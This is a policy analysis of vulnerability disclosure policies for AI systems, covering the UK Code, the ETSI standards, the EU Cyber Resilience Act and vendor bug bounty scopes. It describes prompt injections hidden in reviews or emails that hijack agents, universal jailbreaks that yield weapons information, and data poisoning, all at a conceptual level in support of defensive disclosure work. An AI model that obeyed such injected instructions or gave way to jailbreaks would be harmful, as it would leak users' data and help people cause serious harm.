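The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. Under provision 6.4, developers and system operators "shall implement and publish" a vulnerability disclosure policy that is "clear and accessible". The Code is voluntary, so "shall" indicates a requirement only for organisations that want to claim they follow it.

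The provision covers many organisations that would not call themselves AI companies. Anyone who adapts a model counts as a developer, and a firm that only uses a bought-in AI tool internally is likely to count as a system operator. If the travel company and its model supplier both follow the Code, each needs a policy. The government excluded academics who build systems purely for research, and companies that only resell models are unlikely to be in scope.

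The Code does not list what the policy should contain. The government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write a guide that does, and NCSC officials reviewed each draft. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* calls for a policy that explains how to report vulnerabilities, "including timelines for acknowledgment and resolution", and gives an example for each of four scenarios.

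| Scenario | Who is in it | Example for provision 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | A large enterprise, small retailer, hospital or local council using another company's model | Develop a policy with the NCSC toolkit |
| Fraud detection | A mid-size software company that trains an existing open model further and hosts the result | Develop a policy that complies with ISO/IEC 29147:2018 |
| LLM platform | A technology company selling access to its own large language model | Similar to fraud detection |
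| Open-access model | A small organisation building a language model for a specific use, such as legal work or farming advice | Publish a policy with a contact email for AI vulnerabilities and a promise to respond within 48 hours |

None of the four examples guarantees the timelines that Sotiropoulos asks for. The toolkit's template sets times for response and triage but not for resolution, and the policy clause of ISO/IEC 29147 requires no times. The 48-hour promise covers the first response. An organisation that wants to follow the guide fully has to set its own resolution time, whichever example it starts from. It could promise a decision rather than a fix by a certain date, since a reasoned decision not to fix also resolves a report.

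### Should size and role decide?

The examples are not binding, and Sotiropoulos notes that organisations can meet the Code in other ways. A retailer with one chatbot can use the toolkit to produce a working policy in an afternoon, and has little use for a standard that devotes a clause to the format of advisories. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other products needs that level of detail.

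The harm a vulnerability can do depends on the data and tools the system can reach, and the operator's size or role is a poor guide to either. The chatbot scenario groups a small shop with a hospital, whose assistant may handle appointments and health questions. McHire was also a chatbot app, with more than 64 million applicants' records behind it. Chatbot operators also depend on a supplier for the model, so they need the standard's material on coordinating several vendors more than a company that makes everything itself does.

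The open-access example seems the least sound. Other people download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies. The developer needs a way to warn users, which the example leaves out. The example also gives the smallest organisation the shortest deadline to reply, 48 hours compared with the toolkit's five working days. If two people maintain a farming model and a report arrives on a Friday evening, they could miss the deadline before Monday. An automatic reply might meet it, but would not tell the finder that anyone had read the report.

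The NCSC presents the toolkit as a starting point and refers readers to ISO/IEC 29147 for more. Any of these organisations could use both, adapting the template for its public policy and using the standard for the work behind it. How far it goes beyond the template should depend on how many others run the component, who can fix it, and what the system can access. A small open-model developer could manage with the template, a realistic response time and a security notice on the download page.

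### From the UK Code to the European standard

The government intended the Code as the basis for an international standard and took it to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The sentence in provision 6.4 has stayed the same at every stage.

| Document | Date | Where the sentence appears |
|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice | January 2025 | Provision 6.4 |
| ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification | April 2025 | Provision 5.2.2-4 |
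| ETSI TR 104 128, a guide to the specification | May 2025 | Clause 6.6.4, quoted with examples |
| ETSI EN 304 223, a European Standard | December 2025 | Provision 5.2.2-4 |

The text around it did change. The technical specification, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also includes organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance in its definition of a system operator. A contractor that keeps a hospital's chatbot running may therefore need its own disclosure policy. ETSI also noted that developers can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act and operators can be "deployers".

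TR 104 128 repeats the UK guide's four examples almost word for word, including the 48 hours. It also gives example patching times for third-party components in a chatbot app: 48 hours for critical vulnerabilities, 14 days for moderate and 30 days for low-risk. These are the closest the report comes to a resolution timeline, but they suit known flaws in ordinary software libraries better than a fault in a model's weights.

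In December 2025 ETSI reissued the specification as a European Standard, EN 304 223, under the same title. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The specification had listed 21 documents as necessary for applying it, but the European Standard lists them only as background reading. Neither version lists ISO/IEC 29147 or the NCSC toolkit. Those two documents appear in TR 104 128, which nobody has to follow to conform.

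An assessor working from the European Standard alone therefore checks only whether a policy is "clear" and "accessible". A policy without response times, scope or any mention of the model could probably pass. ETSI's conformity assessment document, TS 104 216, may make the test stricter. Wired-Gov reported that it was still in development when the European Standard came out, and that the UK Code would soon change to match the new standard, so a policy that cites provision 6.4 should give the Code's date.

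### Trying the template on a model

If the travel company copies the NCSC template for its booking assistant, a finder who comes across a stranger's itinerary after a few prompts can easily report it. But someone who tests the model methodically will soon do something the template prohibits.

The ban on denial of service gives "a high volume of requests" as its example. Strictly, it covers only requests that overwhelm the service, but the template does not specify how many that is, and model testing takes a lot of them. If a prompt injection hidden in a hotel review succeeds once in every 50 attempts, a finder needs about 150 attempts with the same wording to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once (0.98^149 is just under 0.05). Testers usually try many wordings, often with automated tools that a cautious lawyer might class as high-intensity scanning. The company could solve this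 by publishing a limit, such as requests per minute, and allowing automated testing below it.

The template bars finders from even reporting denial of service. For a website, this spares staff reports that enough traffic would bring the site down. But with a language model, one short prompt might set off an extremely long and expensive computation. Sotiropoulos lists "Model Denial of Service" among the threats his guide addresses, so an operator who follows his advice and copies the template would refuse reports of a threat it is supposed to manage.

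The ban on reporting non-exploitable vulnerabilities could also exclude reports from careful finders. For example, a finder might show that a hotel review can make the assistant add a harmless word to its answer. This suggests that hidden instructions can control the assistant, but the company could dismiss it as non-exploitable. To prove otherwise, the finder would have to make the assistant change a booking or reveal someone's data, which the template also forbids. The 2018 standard's definition of a vulnerability does not depend on exploitability, and the company would do better to accept any repeatable breach of the assistant's rules, supported by harmless evidence.

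Several other rules need rewording. A test booking modifies the company's data, so finders need test accounts. The ban on social engineering covers "infrastructure" as well as staff, so it arguably forbids lying to a chatbot, which is an ordinary way to test one. The rule on reporting channels would stop a finder from telling the model's developer about a flaw that only the developer can fix. Carroll and Curry would have broken this rule by writing to McDonald's and Paradox.ai together, unless the published contact details had covered both.

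Provision 6.2 of the Code requires developers who offer outside access to a model through an API, the interface that other software uses, to protect it against attacks. For chatbots, Sotiropoulos suggests flagging repeated requests with unusual input patterns, and for fraud detection, watching for query volumes that may indicate "adversarial testing". A finder's work looks just like this, so even if the disclosure policy is clear, the people who run the company's monitoring may block invited finders unless they know what the policy permits.

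The 2026 joint guidance from CISA and its partners only partly helps. It recommends the widest possible scope and testing methods that resemble real attacks, limited to what is needed to confirm a vulnerability. But it lists "repeatedly accessing the system" as an example of an activity that a policy may prohibit. That restriction makes sense for someone who has broken into a server and keeps going back, but for a chatbot it would rule out sending the same prompt twice to check whether a result can be reproduced.

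## Which laws require a policy, and how many AI vendors publish one

The UK Code, the European standard based on it, and ISO/IEC 29147 are all voluntary. The clearest legal duty to have a vulnerability disclosure policy comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. From 11 December 2027, it will apply to companies that supply software for customers to install, including AI software, but it mostly excludes AI services that run on the vendor's own servers. The main AI-specific laws require developers to report incidents, but not to tell outsiders how to report a vulnerability. Most AI vendors that publish a policy today therefore do so by choice, and in 2025 more than a third of AI vendors had no public reporting channel.

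### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. The European Commission adopted guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance says that the Act covers software only if customers download, install or otherwise receive it and run it on their own systems. Software that runs remotely is usually a service, which the Act does not cover. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

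A coding assistant that programmers install is therefore a product, while a chatbot on a website usually isn't. People reached both McHire and Eurostar's chatbot through websites, so the Act would probably not have covered either.

As an exception, the Act covers software on a remote server if a product needs that software to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed it or had it developed. Suppose the travel company from the earlier examples puts its booking assistant in a phone app. The app is a product, and the Act also covers the server software that the company wrote to look up bookings. The Act probably does not cover the language model, because it excludes cloud services that someone else designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. If the company offers the same assistant only on its website, the Act does not cover the booking software either. Whether the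 Act covers a vulnerability in that software could therefore depend on whether the customer used the app or the website.

Larger cloud providers come under the NIS2 directive instead. Its required security measures include vulnerability handling and disclosure, but it doesn't explicitly require a public policy with a contact address. A company that sells access to a hosted model may well count as a cloud provider, since the directive covers software offered as a service.

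It is less clear how the Act applies to open models. According to Orrick, free and open-source software is on the market only if the supplier charges for it or makes money from it in certain other ways, such as requiring personal data as a condition of use. A company that offers both a paid and a free version has lighter duties for the free one, and an individual who gives software away has none. But the Act counts software as open source only if its licence lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it. Some developers release model weights under licences that forbid certain uses, so these models may not qualify.

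Anyone who substantially modifies another company's product becomes its manufacturer under the Act. A firm that retrains someone else's model and sells the result as installed software would therefore probably need its own disclosure policy. The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act, which might settle some of these questions.

### A policy that the vendor has to enforce

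Manufacturers must "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure", as *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) policy* quotes Annex I. Annex II, as published on cyberresilienceact.eu, also requires them to tell users where to report vulnerabilities and where to find the policy.

The duty doesn't specify the policy's contents, set a deadline for answering a finder or require a safe harbour. But manufacturers must "enforce" the policy, so publishing it is not enough. A manufacturer whose contractor closed every valid report on a subject, as HackerOne's staff did at Lovable, would have trouble showing that it enforced its policy. The maximum fine for breaching the Act's essential requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

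Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless they expect people to use the product for less time. AI vendors often replace a model within a year or two. If customers still run the old model on their own machines, the vendor may have to keep accepting reports about it after the people who trained it have moved to other work.

### Exploited vulnerabilities and the 24-hour deadline

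Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required manufacturers to notify the authorities of actively exploited vulnerabilities and of severe incidents that affect the security of their products. Jones Day notes that this requirement covers products on the market before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
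|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | One month after the full notification |

The first two deadlines both run from the moment a vendor learns of an attack. If that is 9 a.m. on Monday, the warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The notification goes through a confidential platform to the national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) mistakenly states that manufacturers must "publish a public report".

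A finder's report does not normally trigger the 24-hour deadline for reporting an actively exploited vulnerability. A vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and a finder who tests their own account is not a malicious actor. The deadline may apply if the finder also sends a link to a forum where criminals are trading stolen itineraries. Whoever reads the reports therefore has to look for signs of exploitation on the first day, even if the policy gives the company a week to reply.

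According to Orrick, the Commission wants "becoming aware" to mean the same as in EU rules on personal data breaches. Under those rules, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, so a vendor may briefly check a report before it counts as aware.

The 14-day period for the final report begins when a remedy is available, and a weakness in an AI model's weights may not have one for months. The Act's drafters may not have had this problem in mind. The Act also accepts mitigating measures, so a new output filter would probably start the 14 days even though the model had not changed.

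It is also unclear how many AI failures count as vulnerabilities under the Act, which defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is closer to the one in the 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 29147 than to the one in the 2018 edition. Attackers who use prompt injection to steal files through an installed assistant are plainly exploiting a vulnerability, but someone who gets the same assistant to write forbidden text without harming any system or data may not be.

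### The AI laws concern incidents

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to protect them adequately against cyberattack, track serious incidents and report those incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that causes harm such as a death, serious property damage or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a vulnerability that a finder reports before anyone has come to harm does not count.

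Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It sets deadlines for initial incident reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies, notes that Measure 3.5 of the code mentions bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release. This is the closest the code's monitoring rules come to a disclosure policy, but signatories can choose other methods.

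Some AI systems, such as installed software that ranks job applicants, are both products under the Cyber Resilience Act and "high-risk" under the AI Act. Their makers can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, which include having a vulnerability disclosure policy.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers, those that train the largest models, since 1 January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report these incidents to the office, but their reports go to the state, not to the developer, and an unexploited vulnerability does not count as an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January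 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois SB 315 alongside these two. All three laws require large frontier developers to say how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The developer chooses which evaluators to work with, so it could comply fully and still have no address where anyone else can report a vulnerability.

The US rule that requires disclosure policies, Binding Operational Directive 20-01, applies to federal civilian agencies. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued it in September 2020, giving agencies 180 days to publish a policy and two years to bring all their internet-accessible systems into its scope. The policy must state which systems finders may test and how, where to send a report, and when to expect an acknowledgement. It must also promise not to pursue legal action against people who test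 in good faith. The directive requires several elements that ISO/IEC 29147 only recommends or leaves optional. It probably covers a chatbot on an agency's public website, but it places no duty on the company that developed the model.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Vulnerabilities or incidents? | Requires a public policy? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: disclosure policy | Manufacturers of installed software and devices | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 11 December 2027 |
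| Cyber Resilience Act: notification | The same manufacturers | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | No | 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Incidents | No | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Mainly incidents | No | Voluntary |
| UK connected-product regulations | Manufacturers of consumer smart devices | Vulnerabilities | A contact and reply times | 29 April 2024 |
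| BOD 20-01 | US federal civilian agencies | Vulnerabilities | Yes | September 2020 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Incidents | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Incidents | No | 1 January 2027 |

### Counting AI vendors' policies

The broadest count of what AI vendors publish covers 264 companies, with data up to August 2025. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, drew their sample from lists of products in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They counted each company once, under its most central product, so a company that sells both a model and a coding assistant counts as a model provider. They left out companies that merely put an AI chatbot on their website, which would exclude McDonald's and Eurostar.

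The search for policies covered a database of security.txt files, three bug bounty platforms and the web, then each company's own site. It produced 168 documents. A document counted as a bounty if it offered money, as an unpaid programme if it set out scope and rules without payment, and as a bare contact if it gave only an address and a few lines of text.

The researchers then used the documents' headings to sort the text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, extending a scheme from earlier research. They also coded 422 passages by theme from the 48 policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is a good score, but one researcher coded the rest alone. Deciding whether a policy exists takes less judgement,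 so those figures are probably the most reliable.

Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme and 8% gave only a contact. The remaining 36%, or 96 companies, had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. About a quarter of those 96 had a page describing their security, but it gave no contact for reporting a vulnerability.

Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI vendors that had some channel with the 72% of the hundred largest US companies that had a bounty. Only 40% of the AI vendors had a bounty, so the like-for-like gap is 32 percentage points rather than 8. Many AI vendors are young and far smaller than those companies, however, and size could account for much of the gap.

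Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning. The researchers suggest that attackers may find such platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. But customers often install this software themselves, so some of these vendors may need a policy under the Cyber Resilience Act by December 2027.

Only 18% of all vendors mentioned AI issues in their policies, though 48% of model providers did. Another 24% of all vendors described only traditional vulnerabilities, and 22% had a channel but did not say which kinds of vulnerability they wanted reported. Many of the policies that mentioned AI excluded jailbreaks.

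### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues divide the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | 9 encourage AI reports and explain what they want; 29 add AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy; 8 send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | 66 have their own policies, which do not mention AI; 49 use a bounty platform whose report form has AI categories |
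| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no channel; 7 explicitly refuse AI reports |

The name of the last profile is misleading because it suggests that 39% of vendors turn AI reports away. Only seven companies, under 3% of the sample, said they do, and one of them, the bank Nubank, called the exclusion temporary. The other 96 companies in the profile had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability. It would be better to count the two groups separately, because a company that hasn't thought about outside reports needs a contact address, while one that has decided against AI reports needs persuading.

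A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still accept reports of them. The policy of Cursor, a coding assistant, did not mention them, yet the company had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code through its agent. Many vendors with similar policies would probably accept a report like that, because the result is a serious breach whatever the method. Finders with less obvious cases have to guess whether their reports would be accepted.

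The study identifies only 48 vendors whose policies mention AI, but its counts of 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse AI reports total 53. This discrepancy of five vendors out of 264 would not change the overall conclusion.

The study's history of AI mentions is less reliable. Seven companies made AI-related changes to their policies in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024, which fits the spread of chatbots. But the study also lists Asana, which makes project management software, as inviting reports of prompt injection in 2020, and gives the month as March in one place and June in another. People only began using the term for attacks on language models in September 2022, so either the date is wrong or the policy used the term for something else.

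Vendors may accept more AI reports than the figures suggest. The researchers knew of ten private bounties, whose rules only invited finders can see, and there may be others they could not detect. The sample also favours established companies that Gartner lists and mostly leaves out small firms that build on another company's model. The researchers' preliminary look at those small firms suggested that they had not begun to address AI vulnerabilities, so the share without a channel could easily be higher than 36% among all companies that offer an AI product.

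The count also can't show whether anyone answers, which Eurostar and Lovable failed to do despite having programmes.

### What had changed by mid-2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the count on the same scale. The Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers only nine large developers, and it covers bounties for flaws in AI behaviour rather than disclosure policies as a whole.

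| Developer | Bounty programme in the index |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private, through HackerOne; up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI | By invitation or application, from 23 April to 22 June 2026; $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak on five biology questions |
| Google DeepMind | Open to almost anyone; up to $20,000 |
| Meta | Open; $500 to $30,000, for privacy and security issues only |
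| xAI | Covers traditional security flaws and excludes model behaviour; up to $20,000 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No public programme found |

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of questions. Piao and colleagues had quoted OpenAI as saying that model security issues were "not well suited for bug bounty programs", but by 2026 the company was paying for one narrow kind, the universal jailbreak. Google had also launched a reward programme specifically for AI products. The terms the index describes for xAI, by contrast, date from the spring of 2025, before the study ended.

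The index's summary praises Meta for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed comparison describes its programme as limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. The comparison is probably more reliable because it is more specific.

The index doesn't establish whether the four developers without a public bounty accept unpaid reports, so it can't show whether the share of vendors with no reporting channel has fallen since August 2025. The leading American developers have become somewhat more willing to pay for certain jailbreaks, usually under confidentiality terms. There is no newer evidence on the many smaller vendors in the earlier sample, and those that only offer hosted services face little legal pressure to change.

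## Which AI failures a policy should cover

The 48 vendors whose policies mention AI vulnerabilities differ on which ones they accept reports of. All those that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it, while most that mention jailbreaks refuse such reports. Money and staff time explain some of this, but vendors also disagree about what a vulnerability is. Piao and colleagues describe two positions. The first is that an AI failure matters only if it breaches a security property, so existing policies suffice. The second is that AI failures differ enough from software flaws that policies need a new scope.

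### The argument that existing policies suffice

Security specialists usually sort breaches by three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that nobody alters data or systems without authority, and availability means that a system works when its users need it. The argument then has four steps:

1. A disclosure policy exists to help a vendor protect the security properties of its systems.
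2. The way a failure comes about makes no difference to whether it breaches one of them.
3. An ordinary policy therefore already covers every AI failure that breaches a security property.
4. A failure that breaches none is not a security problem, and reports of it belong with customer support or the product team.

Piao and colleagues illustrate the second step with a command that leaks sensitive data, which is a vulnerability whether the attacker inserts it into a database query or a language model's input. For the fourth step, they draw a comparison with spell-checkers, whose makers are not expected to stop them from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter.

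The fourth step is true by definition under the CVE programme, which assigns reference numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities. Its definition of a vulnerability, quoted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), requires "a negative impact on the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a component. The definition in ISO/IEC 29147:2018 can cover more failures, because a vendor can write its own rule about what its model may help people do.

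The third step has a practical weakness. Even if a policy covers an AI failure in principle, both the finder and the person who reads the report have to realise that it does. A policy that never mentions AI raises the risk of the kind of mistake that led HackerOne's staff to close valid reports about Lovable. Defenders of existing policies can reply that this calls for an extra line naming the AI product, not a new definition of a vulnerability, and they seem right on this narrow point.

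The spell-checker comparison is harder to defend because a capable model may supply expertise that the user lacks, while a spell-checker adds almost nothing to what the letter's author could do alone. Vendors also reserve some capabilities for certain people. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic explained how its model Claude Fable 5 screens requests about hacking. It wrote that legitimate security testing differs from the harmful kind in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic intends to block such requests until it can better limit access to users it trusts. A filter like this acts as a permission check, so someone who gets past it has arguably gained access without authority. A defender of existing policies could accept this and keep the first three steps.

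### The argument for new scope

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. AI failures are probabilistic, so the same input may cause a failure on one attempt and not on the next.
2. They are hard to patch, because no single line of code causes them.
3. They can do serious harm without breaching a security property.
4. A policy written for ordinary software leads finders to withhold such reports and staff to reject them, so policies have to name these failures.

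CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the second step. Machine-learning models learn from data instead of following logic written by a programmer, so their vulnerabilities are often harder to identify precisely than those of ordinary software, though they can be easy to exploit. CSET concludes that some disclosure practices must adapt.

The first step is true but has little to do with scope. Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, and a finder can report how often a fault appears. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends this for faults in a model's output. A vendor can also set a threshold. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked AI agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes but is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in ten would fall below it, but an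 attacker who sent it to the same victim in seven separate emails would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52).

Difficulty of repair isn't a good reason to change the policy's scope either. A vendor that cannot correct a model can restrict the tools it uses or filter its output. The NCSC toolkit already lets staff close a report as useful but not worth a fix, so the ordinary process can handle problems that remain unfixed. Some researchers also dispute how hard the repairs are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have reported jailbreaks to developers, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, developers have more reason to collect examples.

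The third step is the most important. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* would handle it by adding the term "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This clearly covers a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, but it also covers the travel company's booking assistant when it understates a hotel's distance from the beach. A service with millions of users produces such flaws constantly, and a security team that had to triage them would have no time to deal with data theft.

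Supporters of broader coverage reply that, beyond security breaches, a policy should include only failures that could do serious harm. This is a much smaller change than adding a category for all unexpected behaviour. Both sides want reports of any AI failure that breaches a security property. They disagree only about failures that harm someone without a breach, and both consider most of those too minor for a security team.

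### What the policies put in scope

Piao and colleagues found 140 places where policies put a kind of AI vulnerability in or out of scope. The table gives the counts most relevant to the dispute.

| Kind of vulnerability | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
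| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a false answer) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors accept a vulnerability 91% of the time when the policy describes it by the security goal it violates, such as system integrity or authorisation, and less often when the policy names an attack or a consequence. The researchers take this pattern as support for the view that existing policies suffice, but part of the result comes from the wording. "Unauthorised access to data" already means that someone broke a rule, so a vendor could hardly exclude it, whereas "prompt injection" names a method that may lead to a theft or to a harmless poem.

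The numbers are also so small that if one of the eight vendors that exclude jailbreaks changed its policy, the share in scope would rise from 27% to 36%. Each row omits policies that don't mention that kind of vulnerability, so the counts describe only vendors that have taken a position on it.

The study's introduction reports 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, while a later passage reports 42% and 14%. The table's counts yield 45% and 14%. The 17% may come from dividing one by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions. These differences don't affect the order of the rows much, but the counts are safer to cite.

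Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. The incidents come from a public database that relies heavily on media reports, so it probably favours visible failures over thefts that attract little notice. The researchers suggest that vendors track content problems through a dedicated safety channel instead of adding them to disclosure policies.

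### Why vendors exclude failures

Vendors most often excluded AI failures because they had too little demonstrable impact, a reason eight vendors gave. Seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said finders could not reproduce it reliably, four considered the risk low, and two believed they could not patch it. The largest developers combine these reasons in different ways.

Google considers whom a failure affects when deciding whether to cover it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as in force in March 2025, cover prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. They exclude false or harmful content that users produce in their own sessions. Google also excludes help that people could already get elsewhere, such as answers available online. Piao and colleagues quote a further reason for exclusion, that preventing jailbreaks fully "may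 be completely infeasible".

The study takes its title from another sentence in the same rules, "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", and presents it as a reason for exclusion. In the rules, the sentence explains why such risks need protections against large-scale misuse instead of an ordinary fix. Google was offering to pay for reports of these risks, so the sentence is more a reason for a separate programme than for exclusion.

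In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a new programme. It covers issues in which interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, but attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information are in scope. A prompt injection that does either still earns a reward, so someone repeating the 264-vendor count could wrongly record Google as excluding prompt injection entirely.

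Google says it leaves out content problems because a reward programme is not "the right format" for them. It asks people to report them using the buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and could flag a response as unsafe, but could not describe the method used to produce it. They received no acknowledgement.

OpenAI has long given a different reason for excluding model safety issues from its security bounty. In 2024 it told finders that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations unless they had a verifiable security impact, and directed people to a feedback form.

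On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers:

- text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, at least 50% of the time
- an agent that performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale
- other harmful actions by an agent, if the report indicates plausible and material harm
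- model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and other leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information
- ways around account controls, such as evading a ban or defeating checks against automation

The programme's name may mislead finders, because jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI handles some of them in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. It may consider other flaws if they give a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The 2024 test of a discrete fix therefore remains as a condition for exceptions. This condition is sensible for a reward, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum as $7,500. It would work badly as a test of what to report, because a finder outside the company usually cannot tell what a fix would involve.

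Anthropic divides reports by subject, with little explanation. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities in its websites and applications. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and "content issues with model prompts and responses", but welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats, but only from people the company has admitted. For Fable 5, Anthropic added a public HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. The company does not regard a leaked system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its own system prompts.

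When an attack manipulates a model's answer to a single request, Microsoft rates the report by its security impact and assesses content problems separately under its Responsible AI principles. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, uses a similar division, with data theft and prompt injection under security, and hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse material under safety. Microsoft's supplementary guide for rating AI reports covers intentional or malicious behaviour but not accidental failures.

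Meta accepts some AI reports, and Piao and colleagues considered it one of the nine most supportive vendors. It excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Barton-Cooper and Gleave list it among the developers that exclude jailbreaks and content issues from their disclosure programmes.

Most of these are good reasons not to pay for a report, since a company that paid for every successful jailbreak would buy thousands of variations on a few ideas. They are much weaker reasons to refuse a report, because a developer can learn from a failure it cannot yet fix. A bounty can therefore have a narrower scope than the disclosure policy, and a policy that copies the bounty's exclusions loses reports the company would have received for free.

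A second address helps only if someone answers it. xAI, now SpaceXAI, asks people to send reports of model issues to a safety mailbox. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one finder's experience, but the report was about as serious as these reports get.

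### Seven hard cases

The table applies both positions to seven failures. Its last column gives the destination that seems most sensible given the arguments above.

| Failure | If only security properties count | If policies need new scope | Where to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection sends out a user's files | In | In | Security team |
| A jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session | Out | In if the harm is serious | Usually a feedback form |
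| A universal jailbreak gives weapons information | Out, unless a safeguard counts as access control | In | Safeguards team |
| Someone extracts a confidential model | In | In | Security team |
| Someone poisons training data | In | In | Security team |
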